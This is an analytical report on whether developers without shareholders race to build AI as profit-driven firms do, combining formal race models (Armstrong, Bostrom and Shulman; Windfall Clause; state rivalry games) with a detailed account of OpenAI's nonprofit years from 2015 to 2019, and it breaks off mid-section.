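# Whether nonprofit, state-run and open-source AI developers race as profit-driven firms do

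## What racing means and what each explanation predicts

In an AI race, developers hurry to build more capable systems because each expects to lose something if another gets there first. Researchers worry that racing developers will take less care, since a laboratory that spends six months testing a model gives its rivals six months to get ahead. Most leading developers have shareholders or large investors, and some critics blame these backers for the hurry. Others argue that rivals who cannot make binding agreements with one another would race no matter who owned them.

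The two explanations call for different remedies. If the pursuit of profit drives the racing, moving AI development into charities, universities or government laboratories should slow it down. If rivalry drives it, a change of owner will achieve little, and a remedy has to bind all the rivals, by regulation or treaty. A version of this dispute reached a federal court in California in 2026, when Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he helped found as a nonprofit in 2015, of betraying its charitable mission. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the jury never ruled on the merits because it found that Musk had sued too late. The conduct of developers with no shareholders, or no need for early profit, is better evidence of what drives racing than a verdict would have been.

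### Racing and its four signs

In this report, racing means speeding up or taking less care because a rival might get there first. A laboratory may also hurry because chips have become cheaper, its staff are keen, or a grant is about to run out. It is racing only if it would have moved more slowly or taken more precautions without a rival. Nobody can observe that directly, so the cases rely on four signs.

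1. A rival's moves set the timing. A developer brings a release forward after a competitor's announcement, or a government starts a programme in reply to a foreign one. Dates alone are weak evidence, since new hardware reaches everyone at about the same time. Internal messages that name the rival are much stronger.
2. The developer shortens or skips checks. The comparison is with its own earlier practice or its own promises, because a group that never tested much may be careless without racing.
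3. The developer raises spending to match a rival. A growing budget shows little by itself, as larger models cost everybody more.
4. The developer refuses to slow down when slowing was possible. Somebody must have had a real chance to wait and turned it down. Equally, a group that lacked the computers to go faster has shown no restraint by going slowly.

Google's 2023 release of its chatbot Bard illustrates how the signs look in an ordinary profit-driven firm. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), Google declared a "code red" over OpenAI-powered search, changed how much risk it would accept, and rushed Bard out despite opposition from staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. The first two signs are clearly present, and the fourth probably is too, since the objections gave managers a chance to delay the release.

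### The profit-motive account

According to the profit-motive explanation, AI races come from investors' pursuit of returns and would weaken without it. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made this case in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He argued that a more capable model brings revenue and a higher valuation to the company that builds it, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company, so a firm that maximises profit will take more risk than the public would choose. The large sums at stake strengthen this incentive. Lovely noted that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in the year after ChatGPT appeared. He added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission, but by the time he wrote, Google owned DeepMind outright and the other two had taken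 billions from much larger companies. He ended by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, which, according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), again treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang identifies a different source of pressure, the customers. In a New Yorker essay excerpted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey. He thought a developer could not escape the problem by building only AI that offers pro-social solutions, because large companies would pass over such a product, as they would a pro-social consultancy, for an alternative that does more for shareholder value. Chiang's broader view, which *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) takes up,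 is that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

A charity has no shareholders pressing it to race, but if it must sell its product to pay for computers, Chiang's explanation predicts that its customers will press it instead. If a charity raced while selling to companies, that would therefore count against Lovely's claim about owners but not against Chiang's claim about markets. Testing both claims requires a developer with no investors to satisfy and no customers to win.

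Some of Lovely's own reporting fits the account badly. He allowed that some people build AI for "the glory of creating digital superintelligence" and would want that even if it made them no money. A developer at a leading laboratory told him that its leaders expect AI to make money obsolete, so profit-seeking is "largely instrumental", a way to raise funds, though investors then demand real profits. If that is right, racing is partly a cause of profit-seeking, because developers need the money to stay in the race. Musk's emails from OpenAI's nonprofit years also suggest this. O'Brien recounts that Musk wrote in 2018 that competing with Google would take "billions per year immediately", but adds that the parties still dispute how far profit itself led OpenAI to change its form.

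### The coordination-trap account

According to the coordination-trap account, rivals that cannot hold one another to an agreement will race whatever their motives. Its best-known statement is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The entry *Moloch* on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, describes the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium, meaning that everyone is worse off than they could be but nobody can gain by changing course alone.

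Alexander's fish farm example shows the mechanism in numbers. A thousand identical farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. Every owner gains $299 by switching off, whatever the others do. One after another they do so, until all of them earn nothing, a result that no owner wanted or could have prevented alone.

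Fish farmers seek profit, but Alexander's other examples include arms races, the education system and science. In a passage reproduced in the slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, he called capitalism "definitely a piece of it, even a big piece", but added that equating the two is not quite right. An earlier essay by Chiang had presented the fear of superintelligent machines as Silicon Valley's fear of its own capitalism. Alexander (2018) replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that capitalism is one optimisation process among several. Evolution selects for reproductive fitness and politics for electability, and both, like capitalism, do so largely regardless of other human values. Some of his readers reasonably objected that Chiang had been writing about the dangers of capitalism, and that these and the dangers of superintelligent machines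 could both be real.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has put this view bluntly. In an interview that Lovely quotes, he said competitive pressures were so intense that he did not think "intentions particularly matter".

The fish farm example does not show that developers will race "whatever their motives". If a charity devoted to clean water owned one of the farms, it would leave its filter running and be content with its $699. The trap catches rivals who each want something that another can take by moving first, such as money, fame, military advantage or the chance to shape a powerful technology by their own values. A developer who would be just as pleased to see a rival succeed safely has no reason to race. The formal model of AI races represents how much a developer minds a rival winning safely as a variable called enmity. The account therefore depends on competitive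 motives being common among people who found AI laboratories or fund them with government money.

The charity's neighbours in the example earn $300 a month more than it does, and in time they can buy it out. In Alexander's trap, competitors are tempted to take the advantage, and those who decline it "die out". In AI, a careful laboratory that stayed careful would drop out of the group building frontier models, the most capable of their time.

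### An objection from the Soviet Union

A commenter on Lovely's Effective Altruism Forum article disputed that AI risk is mainly a problem of capitalism, arguing that competition between firms is only one source of the drive to advance AI. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It did not handle dangerous technology more safely either, and the commenter gave as examples Chernobyl and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. China's AI industry follows priorities set largely by the state.

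Another participant still expected capitalism to go faster, because AI progress depends on accumulating computers and private owners profit directly from owning them. A planned economy could in theory devote 20 per cent of its output to computing, but the officials who made that decision would gain little more than anyone else. The first commenter accepted this but maintained that the difference was too small to make the economic system a useful way to think about existential risk.

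Lovely made a concession too. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build human-level AI, and Lovely had meant to describe the present situation without claiming much about a different system. But he thought it significant that the leading laboratories were all corporations. Governments have to weigh stability and popular support against growth and military advantage, and he thought them more likely than firms to take on the burden of reducing a risk that would otherwise fall on society.

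Some of the Soviet examples are stronger evidence than others. The weapons programmes show a state without shareholders racing against an enemy, as the coordination-trap account predicts. The accident at the Chernobyl power station is evidence of carelessness, which can exist without a race. Lovely's observation about corporations is also weak evidence, because corporations may lead simply because they could raise the money the work required. By the end, both men were arguing about degree, and neither had offered a way to measure it.

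### What a ban on distributing profit changes

Economists have a more exact account of what a developer loses when it gives up shareholders. In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined a nonprofit as an organization that may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. He used this restriction to explain why nonprofits are common where buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. Someone who donates to famine relief abroad, for example, cannot see whether the food arrives. Managers have less reason to cheat that donor if they cannot keep the money saved by delivering less food.

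Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this into a model in "Not-for-profit entrepreneurs" (2001). In outline, a producer promises a certain quality and then decides how much to deliver. Lowering quality a little saves the marginal cost, c′(q), but brings a penalty b, which may be a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. The owner of a firm keeps every dollar saved, and so lowers quality until c′(q) = b. The head of a nonprofit can benefit from the surplus only through things like a pleasant office or a lighter workload. He or she values each dollar of it at a fraction d of a dollar, and so lowers quality only until d·c′(q) = b. Since each further improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit stops at a higher quality.

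Like the quality in this argument, the safety of an AI model is hard for outsiders to check, but the result carries over only in part. In the argument, cutting corners saves money, and the ban makes money worth less to the person in charge. In a race, cutting corners also saves time, and the ban doesn't reduce the value of being first, because founders who cannot take a nonprofit's surplus can still take credit for its work. The ban also doesn't limit growth, since a nonprofit may spend its whole surplus on a larger computer.

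### The kinds of developer

Developers without ordinary shareholders differ in what they lack, and so in what their conduct can show.

A charity falls under Hansmann's rule but depends on donors, who may have their own views about speed. A founder-funded firm has an owner who may eventually get rich, but no outside investors who want a return soon. Studying such firms therefore tests whether pressure for early profit matters, but reveals little about the effect of profit itself. State programmes are funded by a treasury and answer to ministers, whose rivals are usually other states. Many of them hire private contractors, which do have a profit motive. The wider term "state-linked developer" covers any developer that a government owns, largely funds or directs.

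Volunteer collectives such as EleutherAI, which builds open models, began without owners or much money, and their members work out of interest or principle, or for reputation. University groups have salaries and grants, and compete for publications and for the state of the art, meaning the best published score on a given test. Neither kind of group can usually afford to build a frontier model, so if they race, it is for smaller prizes. Public benefit corporations belong with the profit-driven firms because they have shareholders and may pay them, although the law requires them to weigh a stated public purpose.

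A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The term describes how a model is released, not who owns the developer. A listed company can publish weights to weaken a competitor that sells access, and a charity can keep its weights secret.

### What would count for each account

The table shows how each explanation predicts a developer without shareholders will behave if it is close enough to its rivals for racing to make sense. The last column describes an intermediate result, in which racing weakens but does not disappear. All comparisons are with profit-driven firms in a similar position.

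| Sign | If profit drives racing | If the trap drives racing | If both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows the developer's own readiness or its funder's calendar | Follows rivals' releases as closely as at firms | Follows rivals' releases, but more loosely |
| Checks | Stay in place when a rival pulls ahead | Shrink when a rival pulls ahead | Shrink less often, or by less |
| Spending | Follows the purpose and the budget | Rises with rivals' spending, and the developer seeks new money to keep up | Rises until donors or the treasury refuse |
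| A chance to slow down | The developer takes it | The developer refuses it, or takes it and falls out of the frontier | The developer takes it when the cost is small |

The last entry in the trap column raises a problem. If the account is confirmed both by a nonprofit that races and by one that holds back and falls behind, hardly anything could refute it. The two outcomes should be treated separately. A developer that holds back is evidence against the claim that motives make no difference, even if it later falls behind. Its falling behind supports only the claim about elimination. The strongest evidence against the coordination-trap account would be a developer that repeatedly waited while rivals advanced and still remained at the frontier.

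Those who think the profit motive explains racing can attribute any racing by a nonprofit to the firms around it, since nearly every such developer works in a market where companies set the pace. This is one reason no single case can settle the matter. The defence is weaker where the rival is a state or another nonprofit, and weaker still where the developer already had funding and had nothing to sell.

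## A model of racing in which profit is only one motive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model that turns the dispute between the two accounts into a question of how much profit matters. Several later models build on it.

### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how quickly it could finish without precautions. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

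A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Enmity is therefore the ratio of what a team loses when a rival wins safely to what it would lose in a disaster. Lost revenue raises enmity, but so do lost prestige and distrust of the rival, such as the distrust OpenAI's founders felt towards Google. Enmity falls when the team fears disaster more.

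### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose one team leads by d and both know it. To overtake, the trailing team must cut its own safety to just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, because that is the chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

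The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams with full information. The rules also permit less safe equilibria, in which the trailing team is more reckless and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. But the trailing team gains nothing from the extra recklessness, and if the leader made a mistake, the trailing team could win at a safety level so low that it would rather have lost. The safest equilibrium is therefore the most reasonable one to expect.

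With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75 per cent of the time. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. At 0.25, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.05, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

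### Taking profit out of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues do not break enmity down by motive, so this report assumes an even split to keep the arithmetic simple, with 0.4 of the 0.8 coming from profit and 0.4 from everything else, including distrust, prestige and national security. If both teams stop caring about profit, enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The teams are still racing, because the leader takes full precautions only when enmity has fallen to 0.2, the size of its lead.

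The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

| Part of enmity due to profit | Enmity without profit | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |

Removing profit lowers enmity by exactly as much as profit contributed to it, so the two accounts disagree about the size of that contribution. Equal cuts in enmity, however, lower the risk by different amounts. The first cut of 0.2 lowers it by 8 percentage points and the third by 50. Removing profit would therefore reduce the risk much more between teams that otherwise trust each other than between enemies.

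Removing the profit motive would also achieve little in a close race. With a lead of 0.02, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 97.5 to 95 per cent. Two closely matched charities could therefore behave almost exactly like two firms, even if profit accounted for half of the firms' enmity.

### One charity among firms

The analysis so far assumes that both teams give up profit, but most real cases involve one such developer among profit-driven firms. Armstrong and colleagues assume throughout that enmity is equal across teams, though they mention that it could differ. If it does, the e in d/e is the trailing team's enmity, because that team decides whether to overtake.

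Suppose a charity with no enmity leads a firm whose enmity is 0.8. The charity would be happy to see the firm win safely, but if the charity raised its own safety level above 0.25, the firm would win with a safety level of 0.05. The charity therefore cuts its safety level to 0.25, just as a firm in its place would. If the charity is behind, it never tries to overtake, so the leading firm can take full precautions.

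A nonprofit that cuts its safety checks thus reveals little about its own motives if it is leading, but much more if it is trying to catch up. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also points to the trailing player as the source of danger. In its two-player game, an unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe one moves it 1 step.

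### More teams and more information

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking, which always makes the race safer. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Setting μ at 1 in their formulas gives these average risks of disaster, with and without the profit half of enmity:

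| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.8 | Two teams, e = 0.4 | Five teams, e = 0.8 | Five teams, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own | 63% | 52% | 80% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% | 79% | 60% |

Extra teams always add danger when teams know either no one's capability, including their own, or everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When all capabilities are public, removing the profit half lowers the danger by 24 percentage points with two teams and by 19 with five.

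Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because teams that discover they are nearly level have reason to cut corners. A later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualifies this result. In their model of rival states, revealing capabilities can raise risk, but it can also lower it, since some states learn that they are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge also prevents a state from racing in the mistaken belief that it is behind.

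### Sharing the winnings

If money is part of what sets developers against one another, they could agree in advance to share it. Under a Windfall Clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to the model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and every team rates the donated part with its own enmity, w, on the same scale as e. The race then proceeds as if enmity were

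e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

If e is 0.8 and w is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize lowers enmity to 0.5 and raises the leader's safety in the two-team example from 0.25 to 0.4. A pledge of the whole prize lowers enmity to zero and makes the race completely safe.

Firms may even want to sign the clause. Bova and colleagues regard a race between two firms with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 as typical. In that race, both firms gain from pledging everything if w is at most 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the more they stand to gain. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, and the winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

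A nonprofit resembles a developer that has pledged all its profits while its rivals have pledged none. Donations can reduce only the part of enmity that comes from competing for profit. A gift to medical research will not reassure a government that fears a rival's weapons. With the even split used above, sharing the money could at best lower enmity from 0.8 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues instead treat the whole prize as divisible, like profits or market share, so in their version sharing it can reduce all of enmity.

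### Races between states

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, models a race without shareholders. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less care. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

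Accelerating alone brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. For instance, if A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.2 and c is 1, the gain is 1.8. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with an expected 6 instead of 7. If c were 3, two countries that trusted each other could both stay at the baseline. A country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, since it would lose c either way.

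The gap between A and B has much the same effect as enmity. This gap may well include money, because Abraham and colleagues count access to new markets among the advantages of coming first, alongside military power and influence over standards. Their game therefore shows that states can race without owners who profit, but it does not exclude economic gain as a motive.

Other models of states use even fewer assumptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country cares only about its own capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". If safety work slows progress, both countries cut it to the minimum. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state cuts corners when it is hostile and close behind, and otherwise holds back unless it catches up. Lead and enmity have the same effects in this model as in d/e.

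Fear of losing control of AI can stop such a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing and pausing, where the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. When that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of harm, a mutual pause may hold only if each trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain.

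### Profit-seekers that hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms that care only about profit need not race, so in their model the profit motive alone is not enough to cause racing. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger of running ahead of safety research is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research without a regulator. Either outcome is possible in between. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This is another reason to doubt that ignorance of rivals' progress is safest when developers make more than one choice during a race.

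In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the risk from racing comes from competition for a prize, in this case commercial leadership. In the model, three laboratories compete, and each takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent if they race and 6 per cent under a common rule on speed. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk drops from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes about 91 per cent of the gap. But if the laboratories first take full account of the danger they add, the risk drops to 33 per cent, and competition for the prize explains only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

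Neither figure estimates how much profit contributes in reality, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at a speed he had assumed beforehand. The dependence on order still shows that each force multiplies the other, much as a cut in enmity does more when enmity is already low. Gan also describes a case in which racing stops although every laboratory still wants the prize. If all of them published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases come late and leave things out, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

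### The missing budget

In the Armstrong model, teams make one choice, their capabilities are fixed, and a disaster hurts everybody equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race with many steps, in which a team that skimps on safety bears the risk itself. A careful team therefore has less to fear from a careless rival.

The Armstrong model directly covers only one of the four signs of racing, reduced checks. Its teams cannot raise their spending and do not have to pay for computers. Bova and colleagues count money as part of capability but do not explain where it comes from. Fudenberg and Koh give development no direct cost, and Gan leaves out what laboratories earn during development. The RAND game comes closest to including such earnings, because in a version with repeated rounds countries receive returns before AGI arrives. Cooperation is then harder to sustain if accelerating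 brings higher returns during that period.

This omission matters for any developer that gives up investors, because doing so may lower its capability as well as its interest in profit. The charity in the earlier example leads a firm by 0.2 and can maintain a safety level of 0.25. If donors give less than investors would, its lead might shrink to 0.1. It would then have to cut its safety level to 0.125, which would raise the risk of disaster from 75 to 87.5 per cent. The charity could protect its lead by taking investors' money, but it would then owe them a return.

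## OpenAI as a charity founded to get ahead of Google, 2015–2019

For a little over three years after its launch in December 2015, OpenAI was a charity with no investors and no product to sell. Musk's lawsuit later made its founders' private messages public, so outsiders know more about the reasons for OpenAI's decisions than about those of almost any other AI developer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages from court exhibits and OpenAI's blog posts.

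### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

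Altman was describing the coordination trap, and he took it as a reason for a group with better intentions to try to win. He said the project would support regulation, but in June, when he and Musk were planning a public letter on the subject, he proposed delaying it until the laboratory was running.

Musk was more worried about DeepMind's power than about its profits. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

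The rivalry affected the budget from the start. Shortly before the launch, Musk objected that $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Donations fell far short of that. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit.

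Pay followed the same pattern. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Greg Brockman, who ran the laboratory day to day, reported that Facebook had verbally offered one of his colleagues about $1.25 million a year. Musk told him to go higher, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI had no shareholders, but it still had to compete for researchers with the salaries that profitable firms could offer.

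The charity had more success resisting a supplier. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if it would try out and promote Microsoft's tools. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", Altman agreed with him, and Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion within days. From Chiang's argument about markets, we would expect commercial partners to put this kind of pressure on a charity. OpenAI could refuse because its donors were still paying for most of what it needed.

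### Dota 2 and the cost of computing

That changed in 2017, while OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, starting with a simpler one-on-one version. On 12 June OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that until recently a large cluster of computers had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but had not made a single big experiment any faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since found ways to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, so the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

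A month later Sutskever asked to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000. He put the cost at up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. By comparison, the charity's tax return for 2017 shows $7.9 million spent on cloud computing, about a quarter of its total expenses. Sutskever thought hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after this expansion, but that less than $10 billion would eventually be enough to build AGI. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, and his list of requirements for OpenAI included "the best AI results each year" and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

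Musk told Brockman on 13 July that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The following week Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "another reason to change course". In reply, Brockman proposed a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company for research and hardware, and later a government project.

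In June and July, the Dota project's heavy use of computers persuaded the founders that they needed far more money. On 11 August the program beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota. "This is the triggering event," Musk wrote that night. The victory prompted the founders to start negotiating over a company to raise the money.

### The dispute over control

The talks lasted six weeks. Brockman understood that Musk would accept no less than 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as other investors and directors joined.

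On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their own decisions.

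Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The founders had come to distrust one another for much the same reason they distrusted Google. Each thought AGI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and a ban on distributing profits would not have settled who should control it.

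They then looked for money without Musk in charge. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens, but members of the safety team objected, Musk withdrew his support, and the founders dropped the idea.

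At the end of that month Musk told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind had spent $250 million in 2016, excluding the cost of computing. He did not think OpenAI could raise money on that scale in its current form, but he warned that investors might push a for-profit version in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund it from the car company's revenue. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), the team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote in an email that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google without dramatic change. He said that even several hundred million dollars would be too little and demanded billions a year.

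### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff into it. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything above that would belong to the original nonprofit. For the first investors, who included Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, the limit was 100 times what they put in.

The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company's first duty was to that mission, even if investors lost some or all of their money.

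These rules weakened the profit motive less than one might expect from the word "capped". An investor would reach the limit of 100 times the investment only if the company became extraordinarily successful. Until then, each extra dollar of profit was worth as much to that investor as it would be in an ordinary firm. The board's control was the stronger protection, but it depended on the board's willingness to use it.

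The founders explained the change in a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk. OpenAI had needed to grow much faster than planned because of "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". It expected to need many billions of dollars, and the draft said "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". By this argument, a charity could pay for AI research but could not match its rivals' spending. A year earlier, Brockman had told Musk that wealthy people had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments".

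When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison 2026). It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

### Two attempts at restraint

While they were looking for capital, the founders also warned in the OpenAI Charter of April 2018 that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They promised that if another project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In the formal model's terms, this was a pledge to have no enmity towards such a rival.

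The pledge covered only a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project, and OpenAI would work out the details in separate agreements. The Charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it named nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind. The founders had suspected its head of wanting to rule the world, so OpenAI could have declined to help without breaking its word. The Charter also said that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep racing until the trigger was met.

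The promise survived the move to a capped-profit company. The 2019 draft announcement repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a suitable organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the promise. Not For Private Gain's *November update* counted it among the commitments that remained after the 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI still had it on its website in August 2026. It may now carry less weight. Altman published new principles in April 2026 that, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, don't mention stepping aside for a rival.

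OpenAI's other attempt at restraint was the staged release of GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already published a copy of their own.

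The nine-month delay is evidence that a developer can hold back without a regulator forcing it to. OpenAI lost little by waiting, though, since it had no product that depended on GPT-2 and could go on training larger models. The delay also doesn't show how a charity behaves differently from a company, because three of the four releases came after OpenAI had taken on investors. Secrecy can prevent misuse, but it can also help a laboratory stay ahead, and Sutskever had already told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He gave safety as the reason, arguing that an unscrupulous group with more computers could otherwise use OpenAI's published work to build a dangerous system.

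### Rivalry or ambition

One interpretation of these years is that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, found that this took billions of dollars, and changed its structure to raise the money, so the race created the need for profit. Musk's lawyers argued instead that OpenAI's leaders wanted wealth and that its status as a charity stood in their way.

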